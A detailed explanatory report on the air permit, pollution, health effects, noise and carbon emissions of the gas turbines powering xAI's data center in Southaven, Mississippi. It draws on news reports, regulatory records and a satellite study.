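|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar PGM-130 | Industrial turbine | 17 | 16.5 MW | 280 MW |
| Solar Titan 350 | Industrial turbine | 16 | 35 MW | 560 MW |
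| ProEnergy 6000PE | Converted jet engine | 8 | 48 MW | 384 MW |
| All | | 41 | | 1,224 MW |

The three public figures for the plant's maximum yearly emissions come from the application and the draft permit, so the final limits may differ slightly.

- **NOx:** up to 423 tons, according to AI Directory, which cites The New York Times.
- **Main air pollutants combined, including NOx:** over 1,300 tons.
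- **Greenhouse gases:** over 6 million tons. Oil & Gas Watch's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026) compares this to a year's driving by nearly 1.3 million cars and trucks.

MDEQ also expected that the plant could emit more than 250 tons each of carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds (VOCs) per year. VOCs are carbon-based gases that help form smog.

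The NOx limit is strict for a plant of this size. It allows about a third of a ton a year per megawatt of capacity, or roughly 2 parts per million in the exhaust. The first 27 temporary turbines had a capacity of 576 megawatts, and the NAACP estimated that they could emit 1,700 tons of NOx a year, or about 3 tons per megawatt. By these figures, a permanent turbine is allowed to emit about a ninth as much NOx as a temporary one of the same size could.

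Actual emissions should be lower than the permitted maximums. The greenhouse gas figure is about what 1,240 megawatts of turbines would emit if they ran at full output all year with an efficiency of 36 percent. xAI needs spare turbines, so the average output will be lower. At 70 percent of full output, the plant would emit about 4.2 million tons. NOx would probably fall by a smaller percentage, because catalysts work poorly until they are hot and every start releases extra NOx.

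A turbine with a worn catalyst can exceed its emissions limit, so permits for plants of this size normally require continuous NOx monitors in the exhaust stacks or regular stack tests. Public accounts of the Southaven permit cover the pollution modeling but not the monitoring terms.

### How the state chooses the controls

A major source like this one needs the "best available control technology", which regulators usually choose in five steps:

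1. List every control that might work on this type of equipment.
2. Drop those that are technically impossible.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they remove.
4. Starting from the top, check whether cost, energy use or side effects rule a control out.
5. Choose the best one left and write an emission limit based on what it can achieve.

At Southaven, this led to burners that produce less NOx, oxidation catalysts and selective catalytic reduction (SCR), the ammonia-based system that 14 of the temporary turbines already have. Nozzles spray the ammonia into the exhaust, which then flows through a honeycomb coated with the catalyst. There the ammonia reacts with nitric oxide, the main part of NOx, to form nitrogen and water:

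4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

Ordinary SCR catalysts work best at about 300 to 400 degrees Celsius, but the exhaust of a simple-cycle turbine is around 500, so the operator has to blend in cooler air or use a catalyst made for higher temperatures. The operator also has to control the ammonia dose, because too little leaves NOx in the exhaust and too much releases ammonia, which can form fine particles in the air.

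The oxidation catalyst needs no added chemical. It turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and breaks down some VOCs, including formaldehyde. Neither catalyst reduces the plant's carbon dioxide emissions.

### The eight jet engines in November 2026

News reports in early November 2026 that xAI had installed eight converted jet engines also cited a limit 25 percent higher for some pollutants. The state probably had not relaxed the permit, because the application already included eight ProEnergy engines in January. ProEnergy is the reported supplier of the eight now running, so they are almost certainly the same machines.

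Tom's Hardware reports that the higher limit is for VOCs. Environmentalists also raised concerns about the engines' carbon monoxide emissions, but no report gives a higher limit for carbon monoxide or NOx. Regulators can set a different limit for each type of turbine because a pollution control may work less well on one type than on another.

The looser limit has a small effect on the plant's total VOC emissions. The eight engines make up almost a third of the permitted capacity, so if they emit 25 percent more VOCs per megawatt-hour than the other turbines, the plant's maximum is about 8 percent higher than it would be if every unit had to meet the stricter limit. The permitted totals should not rise, because they come from an application that already included these engines. Actual emissions rise each time xAI starts a new turbine, unless it shuts down a temporary one.

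### From application to appeal

xAI had sent MDEQ pollution modeling for a permanent plant by early August 2025, according to a Daily Memphian report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*. On December 22, Jeffrey Bland of MDEQ sent a first draft of the permit to EPA. Bland wrote that "upper management" wanted it ready for the public by January 15, and asked for any comments by January 6. On January 14, EPA staff referred to a "rush to get this permit finalized". Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with ‘dread’* (2026), a Mississippi Today story, reproduces the emails, which SELC had obtained.

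The public comment period opened on January 16, according to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *MZX Tech LLC*, an entry in the state's permit database. On February 17, a couple hundred people attended a two-and-a-half-hour hearing in Southaven. None of them spoke in favor of the permit, according to Our Tupelo's *Public gives resounding ‘no’ to proposed xAI Southaven permit*.

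Three weeks later, on March 10, the permit board met in Jackson, the state capital. Its members are appointees from state agencies. Six of the seven attended, and all six voted for the permit. The board issued it the next day, about seven months after the process began.

SELC appealed on April 9 on behalf of the NAACP, Young, Gifted & Green, and the Safe and Sound Coalition, a residents' group in Southaven. The board heard two days of testimony and upheld the permit on November 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). A summary in The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* says the agency ruled "in favor of itself".

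The criticism of the appeal process is fair, since the board was reviewing its own vote. An appeal to the same board can correct an obvious mistake at little expense, but it is not an independent review. The opponents' next step would be chancery court, where a state judge can review the decision. The appeal also did not stop construction, and xAI was already running the eight jet engines when the board heard it.

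### When the temporary turbines must leave

xAI's permanent turbines are supposed to replace its temporary ones. The deadlines are in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which MDEQ and MZX Tech signed in July. An appendix lists all 69 temporary turbines with a removal date for each.

| Latest removal date | Turbines | Capacity | Main NOx control |
|---|---|---|---|
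| August 18–28, 2026 | 11 | 290 MW | Water injection |
| December 17, 2026 | 2 | 55 MW | Water injection |
| December 31, 2026 | 14 | 231 MW | SCR |
| March 23–July 14, 2027 | 42 | 1,200 MW | Water injection |

The 14 turbines with SCR are the trailer-mounted Solar units. Thirteen of them may stay longer than the usual 12 months because supply problems delayed some of the permanent turbines. MDEQ justified the extension on the grounds that all 14 can meet the permanent plant's limits, according to the manufacturer's specifications. The other 55 turbines get no extension.

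xAI also agreed to bring in no more temporary turbines after July 15, to report removals every two weeks and to test the emissions of the 14 Solar units. If it breaks a condition for any turbine, that turbine immediately needs a permit.

Under this schedule, the 14 temporary turbines with catalysts have to stop by December 31. The 42 that may stay into 2027 all arrived between March 24 and July 15, after the board granted the permit, and none has a catalyst. From January, any temporary turbine still running in Southaven will therefore have only water injection.

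The appendix also shows that the 69 temporary turbines account for all of the roughly 1,775 megawatts that regulators reported in July. None of them is larger than 30 megawatts, so the eight jet engines were additional capacity. If xAI removed the first 11 turbines on time, it had about 1,870 megawatts in early November, 11 percent more than Epoch AI's estimate of the facility's peak demand. In early 2027, xAI could have as much as 2,400 megawatts of turbines in Southaven, but only if it finishes the permanent plant before it has to remove the last temporary units.

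### The technical objections and MDEQ's answers

In its February comments on the draft, the NAACP (2026) objected that MDEQ had left out the 27 temporary turbines when counting the plant's emissions. It wanted the agency to withdraw the draft and start again, counting every turbine on the site. MDEQ maintains that the temporary turbines are exempt mobile sources and would soon be gone.

This answer would be reasonable if the temporary turbines had left before the permanent ones started. Instead, xAI brought in 42 more, and both kinds have been on the site together since at least early November. This overlap is the opponents' best objection, because the 42 turbines could emit a lot. Most of the NAACP's 1,700-ton estimate for the first 27 must come from the 13 without catalysts, or about 120 to 130 tons each. At that rate, 42 turbines running at full output for a year would emit about 5,000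 tons of NOx, nearly 12 times the draft limit for the whole permanent plant. They will not all run that hard for a year, but even a quarter of that output would emit nearly three times the limit. A federal judge has also rejected the mobile-source argument in the separate suit over the temporary turbines.

Another objection is about smog. In areas that EPA has formally listed as failing a federal air standard, the owner of a new major source must obtain *offsets*, which are cuts in emissions from other polluters nearby, and the source must meet a stricter control standard that gives little weight to cost. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) argues that the Memphis area, including Southaven, currently exceeds the smog limit and that MDEQ's own rules therefore required offsets. MDEQ permitted the plant under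 the rules for areas that officially meet the standard.

Both descriptions of the area can be correct, because EPA can take years to change an area's official status after its air gets worse. Jaricus Whitlock, the head of MDEQ's air division, told the board that the new turbines would keep the area in compliance with national standards. That is a weak answer on smog if the air is already over the limit. MDEQ could still argue that the plant would add too little to count as a cause of the violation. A court could settle whether Mississippi's rules require offsets in that situation.

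SELC also says that MDEQ relied on xAI's own modeling, which in SELC's view minimized or ignored pollution from the plant and other nearby sources. Whitlock answered that MDEQ's modelers and EPA's regional office had "thoroughly scrutinized" the analysis. Applicants normally supply the modeling for this kind of permit, so xAI's role is not a flaw, but the results depend on whether the inputs were right, especially the list of nearby polluters. EPA's involvement counts in MDEQ's favor, though a request for comments within 15 days over Christmas left little time for a thorough review.

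The NAACP also argued that the draft underestimated emissions of fine particles and formaldehyde. MDEQ reportedly gave the same general answer, that pollution would stay within the standards. Stack tests on the finished turbines would be better evidence than either side's estimate. The oxidation catalysts should remove much of the formaldehyde, but the required catalysts remove little of the fine particles.

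### Jobs, taxes and speed

At the March meeting, xAI's Brent Mayo told the board that the permit would secure "lasting economic growth, job creation and technology leadership in Mississippi". The Mississippi Free Press reports that he also said the permit "goes above and beyond what is required by law". That claim is doubtful, because the law already requires the best available controls on a plant of this size.

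Officially, the economic benefits could not have been a reason to grant the permit. Before the February hearing, MDEQ told residents that the board would not consider comments about job creation or economic development. It also excluded comments about noise, traffic, zoning and property values, leaving those issues to local authorities. This ruled out both Mayo's main argument and one of the residents' main complaints.

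The investment may still help explain why the state moved quickly. xAI had recently announced a $20 billion project in Southaven, and the same power plant supplies its data center there. A week before the vote, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised President Trump that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts as the supercomputer's primary power source, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The pending application was for exactly that capacity. Her promise shows the company's confidence but does not prove that the board had already decided.

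The gain in tax revenue is smaller than one might expect from a $20 billion project. Mississippi exempts state-certified data centers from sales tax on computing equipment and, for some years, from state income and franchise taxes. If $15 billion of the project went to exempt equipment, the state would give up about $1.05 billion at the general sales tax rate of 7 percent. Supporters can answer that without the exemption, xAI might have built elsewhere and Mississippi would have collected nothing. Local governments could still gain from property taxes or negotiated payments, and from construction work. However, data centers employ few permanent staff for their cost, and Mayo's reported remarks did not include a number of jobs.

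MDEQ spokesperson Jan Schaefer said xAI's construction schedule depended partly on the one-year limit for temporary turbines, so managers asked whether the draft could be ready in January if the technical review was complete. Schaefer denied that the agency had bypassed any part of the process. Seven months is well within the year the law allows.

A permanent turbine should emit far less NOx than most of the temporary ones, which is a good environmental reason to move quickly. But the benefit only comes when the temporary turbines are removed. MDEQ hurried to meet the one-year limit, then extended it for 13 temporary turbines when the permanent ones were late.

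### Complaints about notice and secrecy

MDEQ announced the March 10 meeting on March 5 and answered the public's comments on Saturday, March 7. The meeting was on the morning of a primary election, about three hours' drive from Southaven. SELC says board members had received a 1,600-page document of public opposition only days earlier. The NAACP called the timing "a textbook example of environmental racism", because it made Black and low-income residents choose between voting and attending.

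MDEQ's director, Chris Wells, replied that the board always meets on the second Tuesday of the month and that its members had received all the comments. The schedule explains why the meeting fell on election day, but not why the board had to vote in March. Waiting until the next regular meeting, on April 14, would have given the board and the public five more weeks, and the first temporary turbines would still have had more than three months left of their original year.

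Residents also complained that they could not reach the company. Jason Haley, who can see the plant from his backyard, said the only way to contact xAI was through Southaven's mayor. Mayo told the board that xAI worked "closely and transparently" with MDEQ and EPA, but this did not address the residents' complaint. After the meeting, he declined to answer reporters' questions and gave only his X account as contact information.

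Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* quotes Krystal Polk, who owns a family home across the street from the turbines, calling the request for public comments "just a formality". The internal emails partly support her view, because managers had set a target date before anyone outside the government could comment. But the emails do not show that the board would have approved a plant that failed the modeling, and Schaefer said the date depended on the plant passing it.

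People in Memphis had even less influence. The nearest Memphis neighborhoods are just over the state line, and residents could submit comments, but the board answers to Mississippi's government. LaTricea Adams of Young, Gifted & Green said that Memphis "was never given a seat at the table".

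## What do the turbines do to the air, health and quiet of the neighborhoods nearby?

Satellite measurements show that nitrogen dioxide over the area around the Southaven plant rose by about half between April and July 2026, and by more in August and September. According to models, the temporary turbines cause roughly four to nine early deaths a year, most of them outside Mississippi. No published study has counted illnesses near the plant. Residents on both sides of the state line are suing over the noise.

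Claims about the pollution rest on four kinds of evidence, which news reports often mix together:

- *Potential emissions* are what the turbines would put out if they ran nearly all the time.
- *Actual emissions* are what leaves the stacks.
- *Exposure* is what people nearby breathe.
- *Illness* is the asthma, heart disease or early death that follows.

### What is in the exhaust

Gas turbines produce NOx because the heat of the flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. NOx inflames the airways and can set off asthma attacks. Carbon monoxide reduces how much oxygen the blood can carry, though it is mostly dangerous indoors because outdoor air dilutes it quickly. Formaldehyde irritates the eyes and throat and can cause cancer after long exposure. Fine particles, or PM2.5, are up to 2.5 micrometers across, small enough to get deep into the lungs and enter the bloodstream. They raise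 the risk of heart attacks, strokes and lung disease, and researchers have found no safe level.

Ozone, the main ingredient of smog, does not come out of the stacks. It forms from NOx in the open air:

1. Turbines emit mostly nitric oxide, which turns into nitrogen dioxide as it mixes with the air.
2. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a single oxygen atom.
3. The atom joins an ordinary oxygen molecule to make ozone.
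4. Nitric oxide would normally destroy that ozone again. Carbon-based gases from traffic, solvents and trees react with the nitric oxide first, so ozone builds up.

Close to the stacks, nitric oxide is so concentrated that it can lower ozone levels. Ozone tends to peak hours later and many miles downwind. NOx also takes hours to react with ammonia in the air and form fine nitrate particles. Air measurements taken beside the plant can therefore miss much of the harm.

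### What the turbines could emit

The most widely quoted estimate of the turbines' emissions comes from Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) and covers about half of the temporary fleet. Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026) gives the details. The emails that gave the count of 59 turbines also included manufacturers' emissions data for 30 of the turbines in Southaven. Reuters assumed that these 30 ran all year at 80 percent of capacity. xAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

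Earthjustice cites the NAACP's emissions estimates for the first 27 turbines, including up to 180 tons of fine particles a year. WPLN News, a Nashville public radio newsroom, reports two emissions totals for a fleet of 59 turbines. One comes from xAI's data and the other from an analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project, who identified the turbine models in aerial photographs.

| Estimate | Turbines | NOx | Carbon monoxide | Formaldehyde |
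|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP, in Earthjustice | First 27 | 1,700 tons | 500 tons | 19 tons |
| Reuters | 30 | almost 2,500 tons | 4,000 tons | 22 tons |
| xAI's data, in WPLN News | 59 | 4,400 tons | not given | not given |
| Environmental Integrity Project, in WPLN News | 59 | 5,300 tons | not given | not given |

The NOx figures are roughly consistent, but the carbon monoxide figures differ eightfold for a similar number of turbines. The mix of turbines probably explains much of the difference. About half of the first 27 have catalysts that remove carbon monoxide, while most of those added later have only water injection, which can leave more carbon monoxide unburned.

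WPLN News's conclusion that the turbines produce more NOx than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas rests on an unfair comparison. It compares what xAI would emit if every turbine ran full time with the 3,921 tons a year that TVA's Cumberland coal plant actually emits.

### What they actually emit

The temporary turbines have no instruments that continuously measure NOx in the exhaust. The July agreement with the state (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*) requires testing, but the requirement covers the 14 Solar units, which are the cleanest in the fleet.

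*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of the turbines' actual emissions. It combines the state's list of turbines with an emission rate for each model and operating records from June, and estimates that the turbines emitted an average of 216 kilograms of NOx an hour from April to July. At that rate, they would emit about 2,100 short tons a year, five times the permanent plant's limit.

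The turbines emitted less than their potential emissions because they ran well below capacity. Qiang and colleagues estimate that units without SCR, the ammonia-based control, emitted 0.46 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour and produced 78 percent of the electricity but 98 percent of the NOx. These estimates imply an average output of about 590 megawatts, roughly 40 percent of the fleet's capacity.

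Two checks support the estimate. Stack tests on two water-injected turbines of the same type at another site measured 0.36 and 0.38 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, and the inventory uses 0.36 for that type. Gas deliveries to Southaven from mid-July to September imply emissions of between 181 and 309 kilograms an hour, or about 1,700 to 3,000 short tons a year. Even the top of that range is below Cumberland's 3,921 tons.

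The plant still emits a very large amount of NOx for a gas plant. Nicholas Mailloux of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told Reuters that the figure for 30 turbines would put the site among the country's 25 gas plants with the highest NOx emissions. Estimated actual emissions from the whole fleet are only about 17 percent lower, so the ranking is probably about right.

### What satellites measured over Southaven

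TEMPO, a NASA instrument in orbit over North America, measures nitrogen dioxide every daylight hour. Qiang and colleagues used its data in three steps:

1. They averaged the nitrogen dioxide in the column of air above each point within 5 kilometers of the turbines.
2. They subtracted the average for similar areas 10 to 20 kilometers away, which removes changes that affected the whole region.
3. They compared the difference with the same dates and hours in 2024 and 2025.

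From April to July 2026, the difference rose by 1.10 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter (95 percent confidence interval, 0.58 to 1.66), an increase of about 49 percent over the area's earlier average of 2.24. A second satellite instrument, which observes once a day, also measured a rise. Relative to past variation at each location, that rise was the largest among 656 urban locations in the United States in any year since 2020.

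The turbines almost certainly caused the increase. It grew with the capacity of the units without SCR, extended downwind and fell by half within about 4 kilometers of the plant. Two TVA gas plants nearby also emit NOx, but their combined emissions would have to be about 75 times higher to explain the increase.

The August and September increase is harder to interpret. It was 2.69 quadrillion molecules, about 2.4 times the spring figure, but judging by gas deliveries, emissions grew by no more than about 43 percent. Wildfire smoke explains only part of the gap, because the increase was still 2.10 quadrillion on smoke-free scans. Slower winds may have let the exhaust build up, or the turbines may have been dirtier than assumed in the inventory.

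These measurements cover a column of air several miles high, so they cannot show whether nitrogen dioxide in the air people breathe at street level exceeded the federal limit. The main results also cover only noon to 4 p.m., so they miss the nights, when calm air can trap pollution near the ground.

Ground monitors could settle this, but the affected area has none. The nearest recently active regulatory monitors for nitrogen dioxide are 25 kilometers away in Tennessee and 28 kilometers away in Arkansas. The Tennessee monitor had no 2026 data in federal records through May, and the only Mississippi monitor with 2026 data was about 530 kilometers from the plant.

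If the temporary turbines without SCR are causing the satellite signal, most of it should disappear when the last of them leave in 2027. The permanent plant's yearly limit averages about 44 kilograms of NOx an hour, which is below the roughly 100 kilograms an hour that Qiang and colleagues calculate their method can detect.

### Why the tests near Colossus 1 looked better

Researchers and officials had already studied the air around Colossus 1 and mostly found little change. But even at its peak, that site had less than a quarter of Southaven's July turbine capacity, so those results do not show that Southaven's turbines have little effect on the air.

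The Memphis mayor's office asked Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis to model how the turbines' exhaust would spread, and Jia took no payment from the city. According to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality*, the inputs came from xAI's application to keep 15 of its more than 30 turbines. In the model, fine particles rose by about 1 percent in two neighborhoods, Boxtown and Riverview, and nitrogen dioxide stayed well below national limits. Fine particles in both neighborhoods were already above the national limit.

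*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, the University of Memphis team's article in The Conversation, adds two checks on the model. Satellite estimates of fine particles showed no significant change after September 1, 2024, when the data center began operating. Two days of measurements by an accredited laboratory in June 2025 also matched the model for fine particles, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and formaldehyde. The laboratory's methods could not detect trace levels of benzene, sulfur dioxide and several other pollutants.

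Those measurements were probably the ones the City of Memphis published. The city's contractor sampled 10 pollutants on June 13 and 16, 2025, at three places, for 10 to 13 hours at a time. *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions* notes that the nearest sampler was two miles from the turbines and that the contractor did not test for ozone. The city found nothing above safety thresholds, and xAI welcomed the results, according to Teslarati. Mayor Paul Young called them a "snapshot in time".

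The tests may also have missed the months with the most exhaust, because Colossus 1 had received its main grid connection six weeks earlier.

Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, reached a more worrying result when they analyzed satellite data for *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, a TIME investigation (Chow, 2025). The peak nitrogen dioxide level near the data center was 79 percent higher after June 2024 than before, although the average across South Memphis was only 3 percent higher.

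These findings can all be true. A plume that passes over a neighborhood only occasionally can raise the peak a lot while barely changing the average. One plant can be a major local source of nitrogen dioxide but hardly change Memphis's total fine particle pollution, because traffic and industry produce so much of it. But a peak depends on just a few observations, so weather could account for part of the 79 percent.

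### How many people the pollution may harm

Qiang and colleagues estimated deaths with a model that simulates how NOx drifts and turns into nitrate particles, calculates how many people breathe them, and applies the added risk of death found in long-term studies of American adults. They estimate that the temporary fleet causes about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. A second model gives an estimate of 6.0. Using a newer study of how fine particles affect mortality raises the main estimate to 8.5.

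Most of these deaths are far from Southaven, because nitrate takes hours to form. Half are within about 150 kilometers of the plant. Tennessee has 35 percent of them, Mississippi 18 percent and other states 47 percent. The added risk to any one person is therefore very small, and a study of local death records would be unlikely to detect it.

The totals are probably too low, because they leave out ozone, particles the turbines emit directly, and asthma caused by nitrogen dioxide. Elsewhere in the study, counting ozone raises the estimated benefit of pollution controls by about a fifth. The missing asthma cases matter most for the nearest neighborhoods, where nitrogen dioxide is highest.

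Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) presents a study the center commissioned from EmPower Analytics Group. The consultants estimate that the permanent plant's 41 turbines would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year, almost as much as the temporary fleet, even though they would emit a fraction of the NOx. The figures are close partly because the consultants count more kinds of harm, including asthma, heart attacks, hospital visits and missed school days.

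The consultants expect fine particles to rise by up to 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter in some communities, with the largest increases in Whitehaven, Horn Lake, Westwood and Southaven. That is about 6 percent of the annual limit of 9 micrograms that EPA set in 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center compares the added risk of death with the average American's risk of dying in a drunk-driving crash, roughly 4 in 100,000 a year.

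The press release's figure for the permanent plant's direct emissions, nearly 20 tons of fine particles a year, looks wrong. The NAACP gives a figure of up to 180 tons for 27 temporary turbines with less than half the plant's capacity. EPA's general emission factor for gas turbines gives about 160 tons for those 27 and more than 300 for the permanent plant. The 20 tons may be a misprint or cover only some of the particles. If the model used that figure, the health damage could be higher than estimated.

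Per megawatt-hour, the temporary fleet and the region's power plants do about equal damage to health when Qiang and colleagues count NOx, sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles. The fleet's NOx does about 3.6 times as much damage as the grid's, but some of the grid's power comes from coal, which adds to its damage from the other two pollutants. Different people live near the grid's plants, however, so this does not help residents of Southaven or south Memphis.

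Adding SCR to every temporary turbine that lacks it would prevent about 88 percent of the modeled deaths. Running the cleanest units first, which requires no new equipment, would prevent 20 to 34 percent. The study finds that SCR on a new turbine is worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years, but only a fifth of its cost over a one-year stay. If Mississippi counted only deaths within its borders, SCR would not pay for itself even over 30 years. A state that judges each rental separately therefore has little economic reason to require SCR, even though the turbine will go on polluting elsewhere.

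### Who lives nearby

According to Earthjustice, homes stand within half a mile of the Southaven plant and six schools are within two miles (*The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution*). Qiang and colleagues use a cutoff in the satellite data to define the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. About 116,000 people live there, including around 30,000 children.

| Area | Black residents | Residents in poverty |
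|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 76% | 27% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | 52% | 18% |
| DeSoto County, Mississippi | 33% | 10% |

About two-thirds of the hotspot's residents live in Tennessee, and 93 percent of those are Black. The share on the Mississippi side works out to about 44 percent. Stanciuc cites a similar figure from Reuters, that 94 percent of Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

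The area had poor air before the turbines arrived. The American Lung Association gave DeSoto County an F for ozone in 2026, and Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi* notes that Memphis has been named an "asthma capital". Reuters cites government data showing high rates of lung disease in nearby Black communities. People with asthma or heart disease are more likely to become ill from the same added pollution.

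Critics base an environmental justice argument on these facts. The NAACP says in its complaint that xAI installed the turbines without regard for the health of nearby residents, who are much more likely to be Black than Americans overall. Mary Rock, an Earthjustice attorney, told Reuters that governments could create "sacrifice zones" in this way. In a letter to Musk, Pallone (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, called the harm to residents' health "an unacceptable trade-off".

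xAI's main reply has been that the turbines were legal. MDEQ told ABC17 News that it takes concerns about emissions and noise seriously, and that all "applicable air quality standards still apply" even without permits. This is weak reassurance for nitrogen dioxide, since no regulatory monitor is close enough to show whether the air meets the standard.

xAI could also say that it chose old industrial properties, and there is no public evidence that it chose them because of who lived nearby. But industry in Memphis has long been concentrated near Black neighborhoods, so reusing those sites adds pollution to the same communities. The unequal burden is real whatever the company intended, and the satellite study documents it well.

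Because of the turbines, Krystal Polk, who has asthma, emptied the family home across the street from the plant and canceled plans to retire there.

### Noise

Residents describe a constant drone, like a jet that never leaves. In *Noise pollution from data centers is coming* (Eggers, 2026), Southaven resident Jason Haley says the sound is not like white noise. "It's a feeling," he says. Haley has lost sleep and given up gardening. In CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*, people also reported migraines and ringing ears. Taylor Logsdon's children told Gaffney that the noise keeps them awake.

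Haley takes sound readings near the turbines, but no systematic public record of neighborhood noise levels has emerged. Most noise limits use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them. At 50 cycles per second, this lowers the reading by about 30 decibels, so an A-weighted reading can be modest while people still feel a strong hum or vibration.

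Eggers writes that the noise may be reaching "dangerous levels", but whether that is right depends on the kind of harm. EPA has long used a 24-hour average of 70 decibels as the level that protects hearing. To protect sleep, the World Health Organization's European office recommends no more than 40 decibels outdoors at night. The complaints are mostly about sleep and stress, and noise can disrupt sleep and cause stress at levels far too low to damage hearing.

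Loudness also grows more slowly than the number of turbines. If all the turbines were equally loud and equally far away, going from 27 to 69 would add about 4 decibels, a clear increase but well short of the 10 that most people hear as twice as loud. For the same reason, removing a few turbines will make little difference to the neighbors.

The plant has a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney reports that it does little to muffle the noise. Walls work best against high-pitched sounds. A 50-hertz hum has a wavelength of about 7 meters, so it bends over the top of a wall and passes into houses more easily than a high-pitched sound does. Tall exhaust stacks can also send sound over the wall. Mufflers in the stacks or enclosures around the machines would usually help more.

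Residents have had little help from local officials. The mayor advised unhappy homeowners to "consider selling", according to CBS News. If the noise has already lowered the price of a house, a family that sells would still take that loss. Logsdon, whose family has a mortgage of about $500 a month, does not think they could afford to move.

On June 8, 2026, Haley, Logsdon and another Southaven resident, Preston Herrington, sued xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech in federal court. Reuters' *Musk's xAI, SpaceX hit with class action over data center 'nuisance'* (2026) reports that they claim the noise has harmed their health and property values. They want to represent more than 10,000 people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI and SpaceX sued over disruptions from data center plant* (2026). SuperTalk adds that they blame cooling equipment as well as turbines, and that the case is before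 Judge Debra Brown, who is also hearing the NAACP's air permit case.

The plaintiffs are suing for *nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with the use of land or with rights the public shares. They don't need to show that the plant lacked a permit, and the permanent plant's air permit would not automatically protect xAI. The source of the noise is easier to prove than the cause of someone's asthma, because neighbors can hear where the noise comes from. It is harder to show how loud the noise is at each house and that 10,000 people have similar enough experiences to sue as a group.

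Residents of southern Memphis filed a second class action in Tennessee on September 23. *Memphis Area Data Center Nuisance, Environmental Harm and Injuries Litigation*, a page by their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, lists dust and ash as well as noise. Burning natural gas leaves almost no ash, so any visible dust is more likely to come from construction or another source.

### Carbon dioxide

Generating one gigawatt all year in simple-cycle turbines releases about 5 million short tons of carbon dioxide:

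1. One gigawatt for a year is 8.76 million megawatt-hours.
2. At 35 percent efficiency, each megawatt-hour takes 9.75 million Btu of gas.
3. Burning a million Btu of gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide, so each megawatt-hour releases about 1,140 pounds.
4. Multiplying by 8.76 million gives 5.0 million short tons.

SELC calculated that 1.4 gigawatts of temporary turbines running full time would emit 7 million to 8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The greenhouse gas total in xAI's permit application supports this figure, because it works out to about 5 million tons per gigawatt. The turbines' implied average output from April to July was about 590 megawatts, which puts their emissions in that period closer to a rate of 3 million tons a year.

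TVA's Cumberland coal plant released 9.4 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2023, according to WPLN News. At a typical emission rate for coal, that means the plant produced a little over 900 megawatts on average. Cumberland therefore emits almost twice as much carbon dioxide as xAI's turbines for the same amount of electricity.

The table compares several ways to supply one gigawatt for a year. The TVA row is a rough calculation that assumes 14 percent coal and 33 percent gas, close to the utility's mix in recent years, with nearly all the rest from nuclear plants and dams.

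| Source of power | Carbon dioxide a year |
|---|---|
| Coal | about 10 million tons |
| Simple-cycle gas turbines | 5.0 million tons |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 3.2 million tons |
| TVA's average mix | about 2.6 million tons |

These figures leave out leaks from wells and pipelines of methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. If 1 percent of the gas leaks, the warming effect over a century rises by about a tenth for either kind of gas plant.

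The TVA average probably understates the carbon dioxide from the grid connection. TVA's nuclear plants and dams already produce nearly all they can, so extra demand mostly makes its gas and coal plants run more. If efficient gas plants supply all of the extra gigawatt, switching from the Southaven turbines saves almost 2 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. If coal supplies more than about a quarter of that gigawatt, the grid power releases more carbon dioxide than the turbines did.
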